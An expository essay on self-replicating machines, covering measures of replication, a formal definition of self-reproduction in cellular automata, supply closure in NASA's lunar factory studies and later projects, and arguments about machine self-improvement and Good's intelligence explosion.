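If each cube in a four-cube robot like Cornell's contained 50 simple pieces, each with a complexity of 1, and a computer chip with a complexity of 50, each cube would have a complexity of 100 and the robot would have a complexity of 400.

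| What the robot receives | Most complex part | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Finished cubes | 100 | 400 ÷ 100 = 4 |
| Loose pieces and finished chips | 50 | 400 ÷ 50 = 8 |
| Loose pieces only, so that it makes its own chips | 1 | 400 ÷ 1 = 400 |

If the robot learned to assemble the cubes, its degree would only double, because the chips would still arrive finished. Chirikjian estimates the degree of artificial replicators so far in the tens or hundreds, and that of a bacterium perhaps in the millions. These figures are rough, and the degree depends on how complexity is measured. The real Cornell robot has a degree of 4 however complex its cubes are, as long as the robot's complexity is just the sum of its cubes' complexities.

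Chirikjian adds that the arrangement of the parts affects the difficulty. A cube can sit in a square slot in 24 ways, so a robot that needs one orientation has to find out which of the 24 the cube is in, which takes about 4.6 bits of information per cube. If someone has already lined up the cubes, the robot needs none of this information. Parts with more symmetry are also easier to assemble, because there are fewer wrong ways to fit them.

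These measures apply once it is clear that the system does the copying, which is a separate problem to settle. According to Adams and Lipson, Chirikjian and his colleagues call a system "replicating" but not "self-replicating" if an outside agent controls any part of the process.

### Doubrovinski's test

A machine that builds its offspring from a description and one that copies itself by inspection can produce identical offspring as long as nothing changes. An observer could tell them apart by bending the parent's arm, because only the machine that copies by inspection would reproduce the bend.

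*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, preprint, November 2026) bases its definition of a self-reproducer on experiments in which an experimenter changes part of the starting pattern on a grid, runs the grid again and examines the copies. An object counts as a self-reproducer only if it can be divided into a code and a machine that meet four conditions.

1. **Multiplication.** For any number *N*, however large, there is a time when at least *N* separate copies exist.
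2. **Inheritance.** At least half of all possible changes to the code show up in a copy. At least half of all changes to the machine leave almost no trace in it, either because the copy's machine comes from the undamaged code or because no copy appears.
3. **Decoding.** A short program can work out the machine from the code and the rule of the grid.
4. **Agency.** If the experimenter blanks out the machine, the number of copies of the code never exceeds some fixed limit.

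Doubrovinski defines "copy" and "short" exactly, using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of *x* given *y*, written *K*(*x* | *y*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *x* from *y*. An object is a copy of its parent if a short program can produce each from the other, allowing for the grid's rule and the positions of the two. A copy with its colours swapped would count, because a short program can swap them back. The surroundings alone must also not account for the copy.

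The Python program that prints its own text illustrates the conditions if a computer automatically runs two copies of whatever the program prints. The stored text is the code and the second line is the machine, because the next program inherits only changes to the stored text. The stored text specifies the second line, and the program prints nothing without that line.

Doubrovinski proves that the definition excludes two of the trivial cases. The spreading "on" state fails the multiplication condition because an "on" region can grow or merge with another but never splits. Every pattern under Fredkin's rule fails the agency condition because the rule keeps copying the code after the machine is gone.

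The preprint also proves that two kinds of simpler criterion cannot work. A criterion calculated only from the record of what happened cannot tell building from copying, because the two can leave identical records. A criterion that ignores the environment's rule can attribute to an object information that the environment already holds. For example, it can count the 40-bit barcode as a rare achievement of the page, even though the photocopier must have the same 40 bits stored inside it.

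### What remains unproved

Doubrovinski conjectures, but does not prove, that von Neumann's machine meets the definition. A proof would have to show that some complete version of the machine makes exact copies forever without any of them colliding. A simulation cannot show this, since it covers only a finite number of generations. The 1995 version would not work for this proof, because each machine could reproduce only once.

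As written, the inheritance condition may even exclude the machine. A random change can put any of 29 states (about 4.9 bits) in each cell of the description, but the machine reads each cell only as a 0 or a 1 (one bit), so it could not pass on most such changes. Limiting the test to changes that leave the description readable would probably solve this. Langton's loop may have a similar problem, since most random changes to its signals would stop it from copying at all.

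The condition is also too lenient because a random change to every cell of a machine will nearly always wreck it, and a wrecked machine makes no copy in which the change could appear. Laing's machines reproduce by examining themselves. If one also carried a plan of itself that it copied but never used, it would seem to meet all four conditions, even though its copies would inherit a bent arm. Small changes that leave the machine working would reveal this inheritance. Without the unused plan, a self-inspecting machine would usually fail the decoding condition, although it does its own copying and would satisfy Langton's criterion.

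The four conditions do not measure how much of the copying an object does itself, and some simple objects may pass. For example, if the rule copies any code that lies next to one special cell, that cell could count as the machine. Doubrovinski therefore proposes measuring the length of the shortest description of any machinery that could do the job, given the rule, which is tiny for the special cell. But "try every machine until one works" is also a short description, so the result might be small even for von Neumann's machine. An alternative measure is the length of the shortest proof that some machinery would go on making copies without limit. A trial-and-error search cannot supply that proof, because it can only confirm the copies made so far. Doubrovinski has not calculated either measure for von Neumann's machine.

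Doubrovinski states that Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's AI model, proposed and wrote the definitions and proofs about self-reproduction. The preprint contains at least one error: a formula gives 121 "on" squares after ten steps of the spreading rule instead of 441. The proof of exclusion does not use that number, and the arguments against both trivial cases are short enough to check by hand. These arguments are more secure than the claim that the definition captures self-reproduction in general.

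### Whether a computer virus reproduces itself

Adams and Lipson argue that relying on the surroundings is not enough to make self-reproduction trivial. People might call a program trivial for using the operating system's copying routine, but cells also rely on the laws of physics. They suggest comparing the simplest surroundings in which each thing can multiply. A bacterium needs energy and raw materials, and a biological virus also needs a living cell. A computer virus needs a working computer, which is far more elaborate than the virus.

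By Langton's criterion, the virus is still a better example of self-reproduction than the photocopied page. It contains instructions for which files to open and what to write in them, and it stops spreading if somebody deletes those instructions. An email attachment that people forward because they find it funny contains no such instructions.

Doubrovinski's conditions give a different result when extended to software. Suppose a virus consists of a joke, which it displays on the screen, and a copying routine. If the joke counts as the code and the routine as the machine, the virus can meet every condition except decoding, because nobody could work out the routine from the joke. The virus copies its routine directly instead of rebuilding it from a description. A virus that stored a description of its routine and built each new routine from it could meet all the conditions.

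Either answer concerns only the program. The virus copies its code but does not make computers, and the same is true of an AI model that copies its own weights.

### The cases compared

Doubrovinski's definition covers only cellular automata, so the last column's entries for software and physical objects extend it by analogy. Machines assembled from complicated parts have particular trouble meeting the requirement that the surroundings must not account for the copy. For example, the cubes on the Cornell table already contained almost everything in the second robot.

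| Case | What the surroundings supply | Directs its own copying (Langton) | One leads to more (Adams and Lipson) | Code and machine (Doubrovinski) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading "on" state | Blank squares and the rule | No | Yes | Fails multiplication (proved) |
| Pattern under Fredkin's rule | Blank squares and the rule | No | Yes | Fails agency (proved) |
| Photocopied page | Photocopier, paper and toner | No | Yes | Fails agency |
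| Crystal | Dissolved ions | No | Yes, unless seeds form easily | Fails agency, since any piece can grow |
| Computer virus | A working computer | Partly | Yes | Usually fails decoding |
| Penrose's blocks | Finished blocks and shaking | Partly | Yes | Surroundings supply most of the copy |
| Cornell robot | Finished cubes and electricity; degree 4 | Yes | Yes, while people supply cubes | Surroundings supply most of the copy |
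| Xenobots | Living frog cells | Partly | Yes, for up to four generations | Surroundings supply most of the copy |
| Langton's loop | Blank cells and the rule | Yes | Yes | Not shown; may fail inheritance |
| Von Neumann's machine | Blank cells and the rule | Yes | Yes | Conjectured to pass |

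## Supply closure

A system's supply closure is the share of the matter, energy, parts, information and labour needed to build it that it provides itself. The Cornell robot picked up finished cubes from a table, and von Neumann's floating machine collected parts that drifted past. A factory that copied itself from rock and sunlight would have to make its own parts and the machines that make them. Full supply closure is stricter than organizational closure, which a system can have even if someone else refines its materials.

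### Matter, energy and information

The NASA group that studied lunar factories in 1980 divided closure into three kinds. *Feasibility*, a section of the group's report, defines them roughly as follows:

- Matter closure: the system can handle matter in every way that building itself requires.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to power the work.
- Information closure: it can command and control every process involved.

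A closed system still takes in ore and sunlight from outside, but it collects them without help. A lunar factory that produced all its own parts and power but relied on operators on Earth for instructions would have matter and energy closure but not information closure. This scheme does not treat labour as a separate category. It counts the need for a person to tighten a bolt as a gap in matter closure and the need for a person to decide which bolt to tighten as a gap in information closure.

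The group also set three tests: the system must be able to make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. Suppose a factory contains 500 electric motors. For motors, it passes the first test if it can make one. It fails the second if its ore yields only enough copper for 300. It fails the third if it makes one a week, because 500 would take nearly ten years, and many of the earliest would have worn out by then.

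### The lunar factory

The group considered two designs. In one, by Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, each factory would build three copies of itself and then switch to making useful products. Three generations would give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. In the other, based on earlier work by Freitas, a 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and grow.

| Part of the seed | Job | Estimated mass, tonnes |
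|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | Help robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, and take back the waste | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | Extracts elements and makes process chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication plant | Makes parts and electronics | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | Store parts and fit them together | 2.1–3.2 |
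| Mobile robots | Install new machines and repair old ones | 4 |
| Central computer | Runs the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |

These estimates total 63 to 145 tonnes. The lowest figure for fabrication cannot include the electronics plant, which the group estimated at 3 tonnes in its summary and 7 tonnes in an appendix.

The robots would spend a year unpacking the seed into a disc 120 metres across. After that, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year. If it doubled every year, it would be equivalent to 512 seeds after ten working years, including the year of unpacking. The group's higher forecast, an output of about a million tonnes a year by then, comes from a second schedule, in which all the existing machines work together on the next one and each new machine starts work immediately. Growth then compounds continuously rather than yearly,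 which multiplies the factory by about 2.7 each year instead of 2.

The group proposed working towards this in stages. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would then assemble another, which the group called the fertility test. In the second, the robot would also assemble other products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and in the fourth, only minerals, ores and soil. The Cornell robot and Lee and Chirikjian's robot belong to the first stage.

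### Finding and filling the gaps

To design a closed factory, the group suggested a procedure that amounts to this:

1. List every part, material and process in the design.
2. Check whether the factory can supply each item at all, then in sufficient quantity, then fast enough.
3. Add a machine or process to fill each gap.
4. Add everything that the new machine needs to the list, and go back to step 2.
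5. When no gaps remain, remove surplus capacity and check again.

The fourth step makes the job long. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix on the Lunar Manufacturing Facility, gives a worked example. The factory needs aluminium, and its process dissolves lunar soil in hydrofluoric acid and later uses sodium to turn the resulting salts into metal. The acid is made by treating a fluorine mineral with sulphuric acid, and the sodium comes from sodium hydroxide, so sulphuric acid and sodium hydroxide go on the list. Hydrofluoric acid corrodes ordinary pipes, so the factory also needs special steel or a protective lining. Sulphuric acid is usually made with a platinum or vanadium catalyst, and both metals are rare on the Moon.

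Here the group could keep the list from growing, because iron oxide also works as a catalyst and the factory would already have it. After several rounds of such additions and substitutions, the list appeared to close at 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 other process chemicals.

Whether the procedure ends depends on how many new kinds of part each kind requires. Suppose a design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making every ten kinds requires machines that contain five new kinds. The list grows by 500 kinds, then 250, then 125, and the total approaches 2,000. If every ten kinds require nine new ones, the total approaches 10,000. If they require ten, the list never ends. Standard screws, motors and bearings help because a new machine made from them adds few new kinds.

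Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued that a solution must exist because all existing machines contain a finite number of parts, which a finite number of machines can make in a finite number of operations. This is true, but it doesn't show that the set of machines would be small enough to land on the Moon, since the machinery of the whole world economy is also finite.

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, acknowledges that a rigorous demonstration of closure would need a list of every screw and spring in the seed, and that compiling and analysing this list would probably take tens of thousands of working hours. The group instead used a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, gears and hoses, and argued that plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could make most of them. This argument gives a reason to think a closed factory is possible, but does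 not provide a design for one.

### Having enough of each element

For each element, the group calculated an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that the factory must process to obtain enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory:

extraction ratio = share of the element in the factory ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered).

Aluminium makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. If half the factory's mass were aluminium and the plant recovered 93 per cent of the aluminium in the soil, as the group assumed, it would need about 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that was 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory.

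A plant that extracts several elements from the same soil has to process enough soil to supply the scarcest one. The group found that a factory using the 84 elements common in American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, while the group's own 18-element design would need 45. The shorter list leaves out copper, so the factory would cut its wire from aluminium sheet. The longer list would also slow replication, and the group estimated that an 84-element factory would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

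In every version the group examined, the factory could obtain more than 90 per cent of its mass from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The rest required between ten and a thousand times as much soil. Importing the last few per cent may therefore be cheaper, at least at first.

### Speed, wear and growth

A factory that can make every part may still make them too slowly. The NASA group assumed that a typical part weighs 100 grams, so a 100-tonne seed has about a million parts. One casting robot would have to make moulds for all of them in a year, in 10,000 batches of 100. That allows 52 minutes per batch, or about 30 seconds per part. The group thought this feasible, but a robot that needed the full 52 minutes would have almost no time for breakdowns.

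Parts also wear out while the factory is making new ones. For example, if the parts of a 100-tonne plant last ten years on average, 10 tonnes wear out each year.

| Parts made per year | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 tonnes | The plant shrinks |
| 10 tonnes | It stays the same size |
| 25 tonnes | It gains 15 tonnes a year at first, and doubles in about 4.6 years |

The last line assumes that new machinery starts work immediately and that output and wear both rise in proportion to the size of the plant. The growth rate is then 25 − 10 = 15 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

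A plant that makes and installs all its own parts as fast as they fail can maintain itself, and one that does so faster can also expand. To reproduce, it may also need to be able to start a new plant on bare ground, which it might not be able to do even if it can replace every one of its own parts one at a time.

The NASA growth tables leave out wear. If a tenth of the lunar factory failed each year, it would grow by 90 per cent a year instead of 100, and ten working years would produce the equivalent of about 320 seeds instead of 512.

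### What a small import adds up to

Around 1980, studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable, but they concerned particular products, not factories that copy themselves. The table shows how much a 100-tonne factory would import at several levels of closure. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, so they require 1,023 copies. These figures are also illustrative.

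| Closure by mass | Imports per copy, tonnes | Imports for ten doublings, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 102,300 |
| 90% | 10 | 10,230 |
| 96% | 4 | 4,092 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,023 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At 96 per cent closure, the factory needs only a twenty-fifth of the freight it would need with no closure. But the imports still total more than 40 times the mass of the original factory, and half of them arrive during the last doubling. Replacing worn-out parts would require imports even after growth stops, about 410 tonnes a year if a tenth of the 1,024 factories wore out annually.

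### Vitamin parts

Engineers use the term "vitamin parts" for the parts that a partly self-reproducing system must import. Freitas and Merkle explain that people likewise reproduce themselves but have to get vitamin C from food, although most other vertebrates make their own. Typical vitamin parts, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microchips, are light but hard to make.

Microchips head the list because the equipment that makes them far outweighs them. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who pointed out that a few ounces of chips require many tons of machinery, and they put the ratio at about 35,000 to one. They expect the problem to ease for machines that build with single atoms, because a molecular arm that has been designed but not built would have only about 50 parts and could make them itself.

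Suppose each copy of a 100-tonne factory needs 20 kilograms of chips, and a chip plant weighs 7 tonnes, the higher of the NASA figures. The plant then weighs as much as the chips for 350 copies. Importing chips takes less freight than importing the plant through the first eight doublings, which need 5.1 tonnes of chips, but more by the end of the ninth. One chip plant could also supply many factories, so not every copy needs its own.

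In this example the factory is 99.98 per cent closed by mass. If the chips are 5,000 of its million parts, it is 99.5 per cent closed by number of parts. But if every robot needs a chip, the factory cannot make a working robot without imports. A factory that imported 4 tonnes of steel girders would be only 96 per cent closed by mass, but it might be able to use cast basalt instead if deliveries stopped.

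Percentage by mass is still a good measure of freight. The NASA group used a version called the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of all inputs needed for replication. Imports with low mass are also easy to store. For example, a tonne of chips would supply 50 copies. Judging how much a system depends on outsiders requires a list of its imports, with how long the stock of each would last and what the system would need to make that import itself.

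### RepRap and River Rouge

Adrian Bowyer started developing RepRap, a 3D printer intended to print its own parts, at the University of Bath in 2005. It could make roughly half of them, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025) says more cautiously that it could make some of its own plastic structural parts. Users had to buy the plastic and the parts that were harder to make (the motors, circuit boards, metal rods and heated nozzle), then assemble the machine by hand.

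The River Rouge complex near Detroit, which Ford began to build in 1918, came much closer to making everything in its product. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100 per cent closure in making cars. Ford's ships brought iron ore, timber and limestone from Ford mines, forests and quarries, and Ford coalfields supplied the fuel. The plant made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle add that the rubber came from Ford's plantations in Brazil, but those plantations suffered badly from disease and never supplied much.

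However, this closure applied to making cars. Closure for self-reproduction would have required River Rouge to make its own blast furnaces, presses and machine tools, and to build another River Rouge with them. The plant also relied on tens of thousands of workers.

### Twelve tonnes on the Moon

A factory might not need to be closed when it lands. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) proposed starting on the Moon with machines that cannot copy themselves. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes diggers, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three robots that people control from Earth. It builds cruder machines, which weigh two and a half times as much because their alloys are weak. Later generations improve on them. Earth supplies the electronics at first, but the share made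 on the Moon rises to 90 per cent in the third generation and 100 per cent in the sixth.

In one model, 12 tonnes of cargo over about 20 years would be enough to reach full closure, with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots on the Moon by the end. A faster schedule would need 41 tonnes of cargo and could end with as much as 40,000 tonnes of machinery.

The 12 tonnes is not the mass of a self-reproducing factory. In the slower schedule, the machinery on the Moon stays near 100 tonnes for some time before its mass grows rapidly. Metzger and colleagues noted that the NASA seed also had a mass of 100 tonnes. When they ran the model without any chip-making on the Moon, imports grew exponentially, even though chips weigh so little.

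The speed test is a serious obstacle for this plan. Metzger and colleagues assumed that each printer could make half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At 0.10 kilograms an hour, with power 70 per cent of the time, a 300-kilogram printer would need about six months to print its own weight. They give about three months, which would require twice the speed. Printing the rest of the equipment as well would take far longer. They suggested using the printers to make moulds and casting most parts in metal, which is much faster. They called their whole assessment very rough, and it leaves out the costs of developing the technology and paying the operators.

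In the lecture slides *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread*, Ellery (2021) assumed a 10-tonne factory with more than 1.5 million descendants after 13 generations. At 96 per cent closure, building those descendants would require over 600,000 tonnes of imports, so his plan requires closure to be complete or extremely close to it.

### Printing a motor

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, has worked for years on the parts that RepRap could not make. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, Ellery (2020) treats printed electric motors as the key to a self-replicating machine. Diggers, pumps, robot arms and printers all need motors, so a printer that could make motors would close many supply gaps at once.

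Live Science's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* reported Ellery's hope of having a fully functioning printed motor within months. The work took longer, and in 2025 Ellery and colleagues described a motor whose parts they had made separately and assembled by hand. They printed the core from plastic filled with iron particles, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed the magnets. The coils were the hardest part. A printable plastic containing copper developed hot spots at 3.4 volts and would have melted at the motor's 12 volts, so the team cut the coils from copper foil with a computer-controlled cutter and removed the waste by hand.

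The motor ran, but poorly, because the coils could not be wound densely enough. The preprint's abstract calls the work a significant step towards self-replicating machines. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025), omits that sentence. The more modest abstract seems right, since people assembled the motor and the experiment did not begin with raw materials.

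The magnets would also be a problem on the Moon. Their alloy is 30 per cent neodymium, and lunar soil contains only 38 parts per million of that metal, according to NASA's figures. At 93 per cent recovery, making one kilogram of the alloy would take more than 8 tonnes of soil. Ellery and colleagues mention iron-based ferrite magnets as an alternative, though the motor would have to be larger to produce the same turning force.

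Others have since printed more of the motor at once. Fabbaloo's *MIT Engineers 3D Print Fully Functional Electric Motor* (2026) reports that MIT engineers built a printer that can use four materials in a single job, including conductive and magnetic ones, and used it to make a working motor. This reduces assembly, but a printer that can make a motor must also make its own extruders and electronics to copy itself.

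Ellery told Live Science that electronics would probably take much longer than motors. He aims to avoid modern microchips by using simpler circuits that a printer might be able to make. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery 2025), he still describes self-replication technology as a near-term capability for humanity. The printed motors only weakly support that forecast, because they are one component of many and even their supply is not yet closed.

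### Whether the workers count as part of the system

Friedman offered what he called an existence proof of closure. He argued that all the factories in the United States, taken together, can clearly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" Freitas and Merkle agree, and consider an economy that produces all of its own structure to be self-replicating, whether people or computers control it.

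Freitas and Merkle report critics' objection that such an economy includes human beings and would soon end if people stopped having children. They answer that medicine might one day abolish ageing, and the same people could then run the factories for ever. This would remove the need for births, but the economy would still need workers and would stop if they left.

They also answer that human control does not matter to the definition. This is reasonable for Friedman's purpose, which was to show that a set of machines can make every machine in the set. American industry is an example of such a set if one ignores its imports, but it is not evidence that the machines could do this without operators. Freitas and Merkle themselves say that a factory that relies on outside control has only partial information closure.

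Computer viruses have been cited as evidence that full information closure is possible, because they spread without anyone directing them. But a virus only has to control the copying of a file on a working computer, while a factory's controller also has to deal with jammed conveyors, impure ore and misshapen castings.

Much of the dispute is about where to draw the system boundary. If the workers are inside it, the system must also supply their food, houses and schools, and it takes about twenty years to produce a new worker. If they are outside it, their labour is an import, probably the hardest one to replace.

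Measures based on mass leave out remote labour, because it has no mass. Metzger and colleagues did not count the operators on Earth in their 12 tonnes, although they expected to need a growing and expensive workforce until the robots could work on their own. Imported labour can be counted in hours, just as imported materials are counted in tonnes. Suppose a factory obtains all its materials locally but needs 10,000 hours of remote control to build each copy. If the number of factories doubles every year, starting from one, the tenth doubling takes 5.12 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 2,600 people. The twentieth takes about 2.6 million people, and the thirty-second would take more people than there are on Earth.

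## Self-improvement

A factory with complete supply closure could copy itself without getting better at anything. To improve, it would have to do its own redesign, which people still do for almost every technology. Redesign requires a measure of improvement and a check on whether a change has raised it. People can supply both without touching the machine, so anyone who claims that a machine improves itself should say who chose the measure and who checks the result.

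### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | Who chose the measure | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a setting | A phone brightens its screen in sunlight | The manufacturer | A light sensor |
| Rewriting its own code | A computer virus scrambles its own text to escape detection | Nobody needs to | Nobody needs to |
| Becoming better on a stated measure | A program learns chess by playing against itself | Programmers, who count wins | The rules of chess, which the computer applies |
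| Becoming better at improving | A program finds a learning method with which it masters its next game in half the time | Programmers, who count training time | A comparison of the old and new methods on the same new game |

These changes can occur separately. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives viruses as an example of software that modifies itself without improving, since their underlying algorithm stays the same. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people wrote its learning algorithm, which did not change as the program got stronger. A program could also become better at improving while its results got worse, for instance if it stopped playing for a week to write a tool for analysing its losses.

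The fourth kind is the hardest to check. If a program learns its second game faster than its first, the second game may be easier. A fair test runs the old and new learning methods on the same game for the same computing time.

Yampolskiy excludes improvements that come from adding more of the same hardware. He argues that a system that buys extra memory runs better but is no better at improving itself, whereas one that invents a faster kind of memory might be. This distinction is doubtful, because a program that improves by trial and error can test twice as many changes with twice as many processors, which helps it improve. He also reports a theory that recursive self-improvement escapes diminishing returns. That prediction should not be part of the definition, because a system that becomes slightly better at improving and then stops has still improved recursively.

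### A machine that outplays its designer

Ashby argued in 1952 that a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, provided it could learn from its own experience. He was answering an old objection that a machine can do only what its designer built into it.

Suppose a weak chess player builds a machine that follows the rules of chess, makes random changes to its own style of play, and keeps the changes that lead to more wins. The designer does not need to know which changes will work, because the machine tests them by playing. Without draws, each result supplies at most one bit of information that the designer did not provide, so a thousand games can supply up to a thousand bits.

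Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, restated the argument in terms of selection. Someone who needs a plumber chooses between the two he knows, which is a selection of one bit. He then asks a secretary to find that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer can choose a standard of success, and the machine can then search far more possibilities than the designer could examine.

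Ashby took the strict view in 1962 that no machine changes its own organization. On that view, the improvement is due to the machine and its opponents together. In any case, the designer did not have to supply it.

Ashby took very seriously the objection that his method's search might take too long. He estimated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best two moves for each side, with ten men a side and six moves for each man. That figure is far too high for chess, because he counted all ten men as moving at once. A player moves one man at a time and so has about 60 choices, which gives about 13 million sequences of four moves, and the machine could check these in 13 seconds.

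The number of possible combinations is still a real problem, and Ashby's best answer was to search part by part. If a solution has 1,000 components with 100 possible values each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, more than any machine could try. If each component can be tested separately, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one a second they take just over a day. The method works only as far as the components are independent. Ashby also pointed out that a search is easier if small changes have small effects. Chess is difficult largely because small changes often have large effects. Moving a rook one square, for example, can sharply change the value of the position.

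His main claim soon proved correct. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who wrote its program.

### Evolution in a computer's memory

Samuel chose the game and the standard of success. Tom Ray's Tierra, a system of reproducing programs from around 1990, had no such standard. Ray wrote one 80-instruction program that copied itself. The system introduced random copying errors and deleted old and faulty programs when memory filled up. Programs that left more copies became more common.

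Shorter programs soon appeared because they took less time to copy. Some, with about 45 instructions, had lost their copying routine and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance to these parasites. The smallest program that could still copy itself unaided had 22 instructions and reproduced nearly six times as fast as Ray's original. Nobody designed it, but no individual program improved itself either. The population improved, and only in the sense that later programs were better at multiplying, though simpler by most other standards.

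Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began to develop in 1993, let experimenters reward programs by a measure of their own. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski and colleagues gave extra computing time to programs that could perform any of nine logical operations. The hardest operation, which compared two numbers digit by digit and marked where they matched, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In 50 further populations, the experimenters rewarded only that operation, and it never evolved. Its evolution had depended on simpler operations evolving first. The Engineer's *Digital evolution* rightly takes such results as evidence that random Darwinian processes can produce complex and useful designs, but here people had chosen to reward the simpler operations.

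### Measuring open-ended evolution

Biological evolution has been producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years. Researchers in artificial life call a system open-ended if it keeps producing novelty in this way, and they have tried to measure open-endedness.

In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a method based on persistence:

1. Give every component, such as a gene or a type of program, a counter that rises for as long as the component survives.
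2. Run a "shadow" version with the same numbers of births and deaths, but with the survivors picked at random.
3. Use the shadow to find out how long a useless component may last by luck. If almost none lasts 200 steps, a component in the real run that passes 200 is probably useful.
4. Count how many new components pass this threshold as time goes on.

Evolution counts as unbounded if useful components keep appearing and their total activity keeps growing. Bedau, Packard and colleagues found this pattern in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they examined. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his system, Geb, had passed the test. However, a finite run cannot show that growth will continue, and the counters measure only how long components last, not how complicated or interesting they are.

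A newer definition, often cited in the literature on self-improving AI, requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable to an observer. Products are novel if they keep surprising the observer, and learnable if studying earlier ones helps the observer predict later ones. A stream of random digits fails because studying earlier digits doesn't help predict later ones. Whether a system meets the definition depends on the observer, since a pattern that surprises a child may be predictable to a mathematician.

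Most runs of artificial evolution eventually level off. Researchers do not agree on one explanation, but several causes seem likely. Avida's list of rewards was finite, so a program that could perform all nine operations had little left to gain except speed. Long programs also take longer to copy and suffer more errors. With one error per thousand instructions, an 80-instruction program copies perfectly 92 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-instruction program only 37 per cent, so extra instructions must bring enough benefit to outweigh these disadvantages. The environments are also simple. Tierra kept evolving for as long as parasites and hosts kept changing the conditions for each other, but memory contained nothing else to adapt to. Ray later spread Tierra over a network of computers, hoping for a burst of complexity like the Cambrian explosion, but none occurred.

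Evolution of this kind also has to wait for a lucky mutation. *The Next Evolution* points out that machines could improve faster if a parent copied what it had learned straight into its offspring's control system or designed a better successor. In 2020 Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific investigation of machines that design their successors, although the idea had long been familiar from science fiction.

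### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the best-known argument about such machines in 1965, and it appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966). It has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
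3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human beings far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

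The usual objection to the first step is that intelligence is not a single quantity. Yampolskiy notes that a change to a general-purpose system may improve its mathematics but damage its writing. Good's definition avoids this problem by requiring superiority at everything, but such a machine is harder to build. A machine superior only at designing AI could start the process, so his argument does not depend on superiority at everything.

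The second step leaves out the time engineers spend making prototypes, waiting for test results and ordering chips from factories. If a new generation takes six months to design and six months to build and test, a machine that designed instantly would only halve the time. Better designs might also need less testing, but the machine would still depend on whoever ran the factories.

Good's third step wrongly compares the machine with individual people. Designing an advanced machine takes thousands of people, using tools and knowledge that others have built up over decades. A machine cleverer than each of them might still be a worse designer than all of them together. Running thousands of copies of the machine is a good answer to this objection if there are enough computers to run them on.

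The fourth step depends on an assumption that Good did not state. The philosopher David Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis, and Yampolskiy summarizes it as the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation. Without it, the improvement from each machine to the next could keep shrinking. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not imply this assumption, so Good's argument, which an article on the technology site Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", proves an explosion only if the assumption is also true.

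### How gains add up

Yampolskiy describes a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Applied to its own code, it might speed up by 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second time and soon not at all. These figures are illustrative, but such gains generally run out because each pass makes the program faster without giving it new optimisation methods.

The long-run result depends on how quickly the gains shrink. In the table, each system gains 10 per cent in the first round, and each gain builds on the ones before it.

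| Later gains | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain (5%, 2.5%, 1.25% …) | 21% above the start | 21% above the start | Levels off about 21% above the start |
| 10% divided by the number of the round (5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) | 33% above | 56% above | No limit, but takes about 620 rounds to double |
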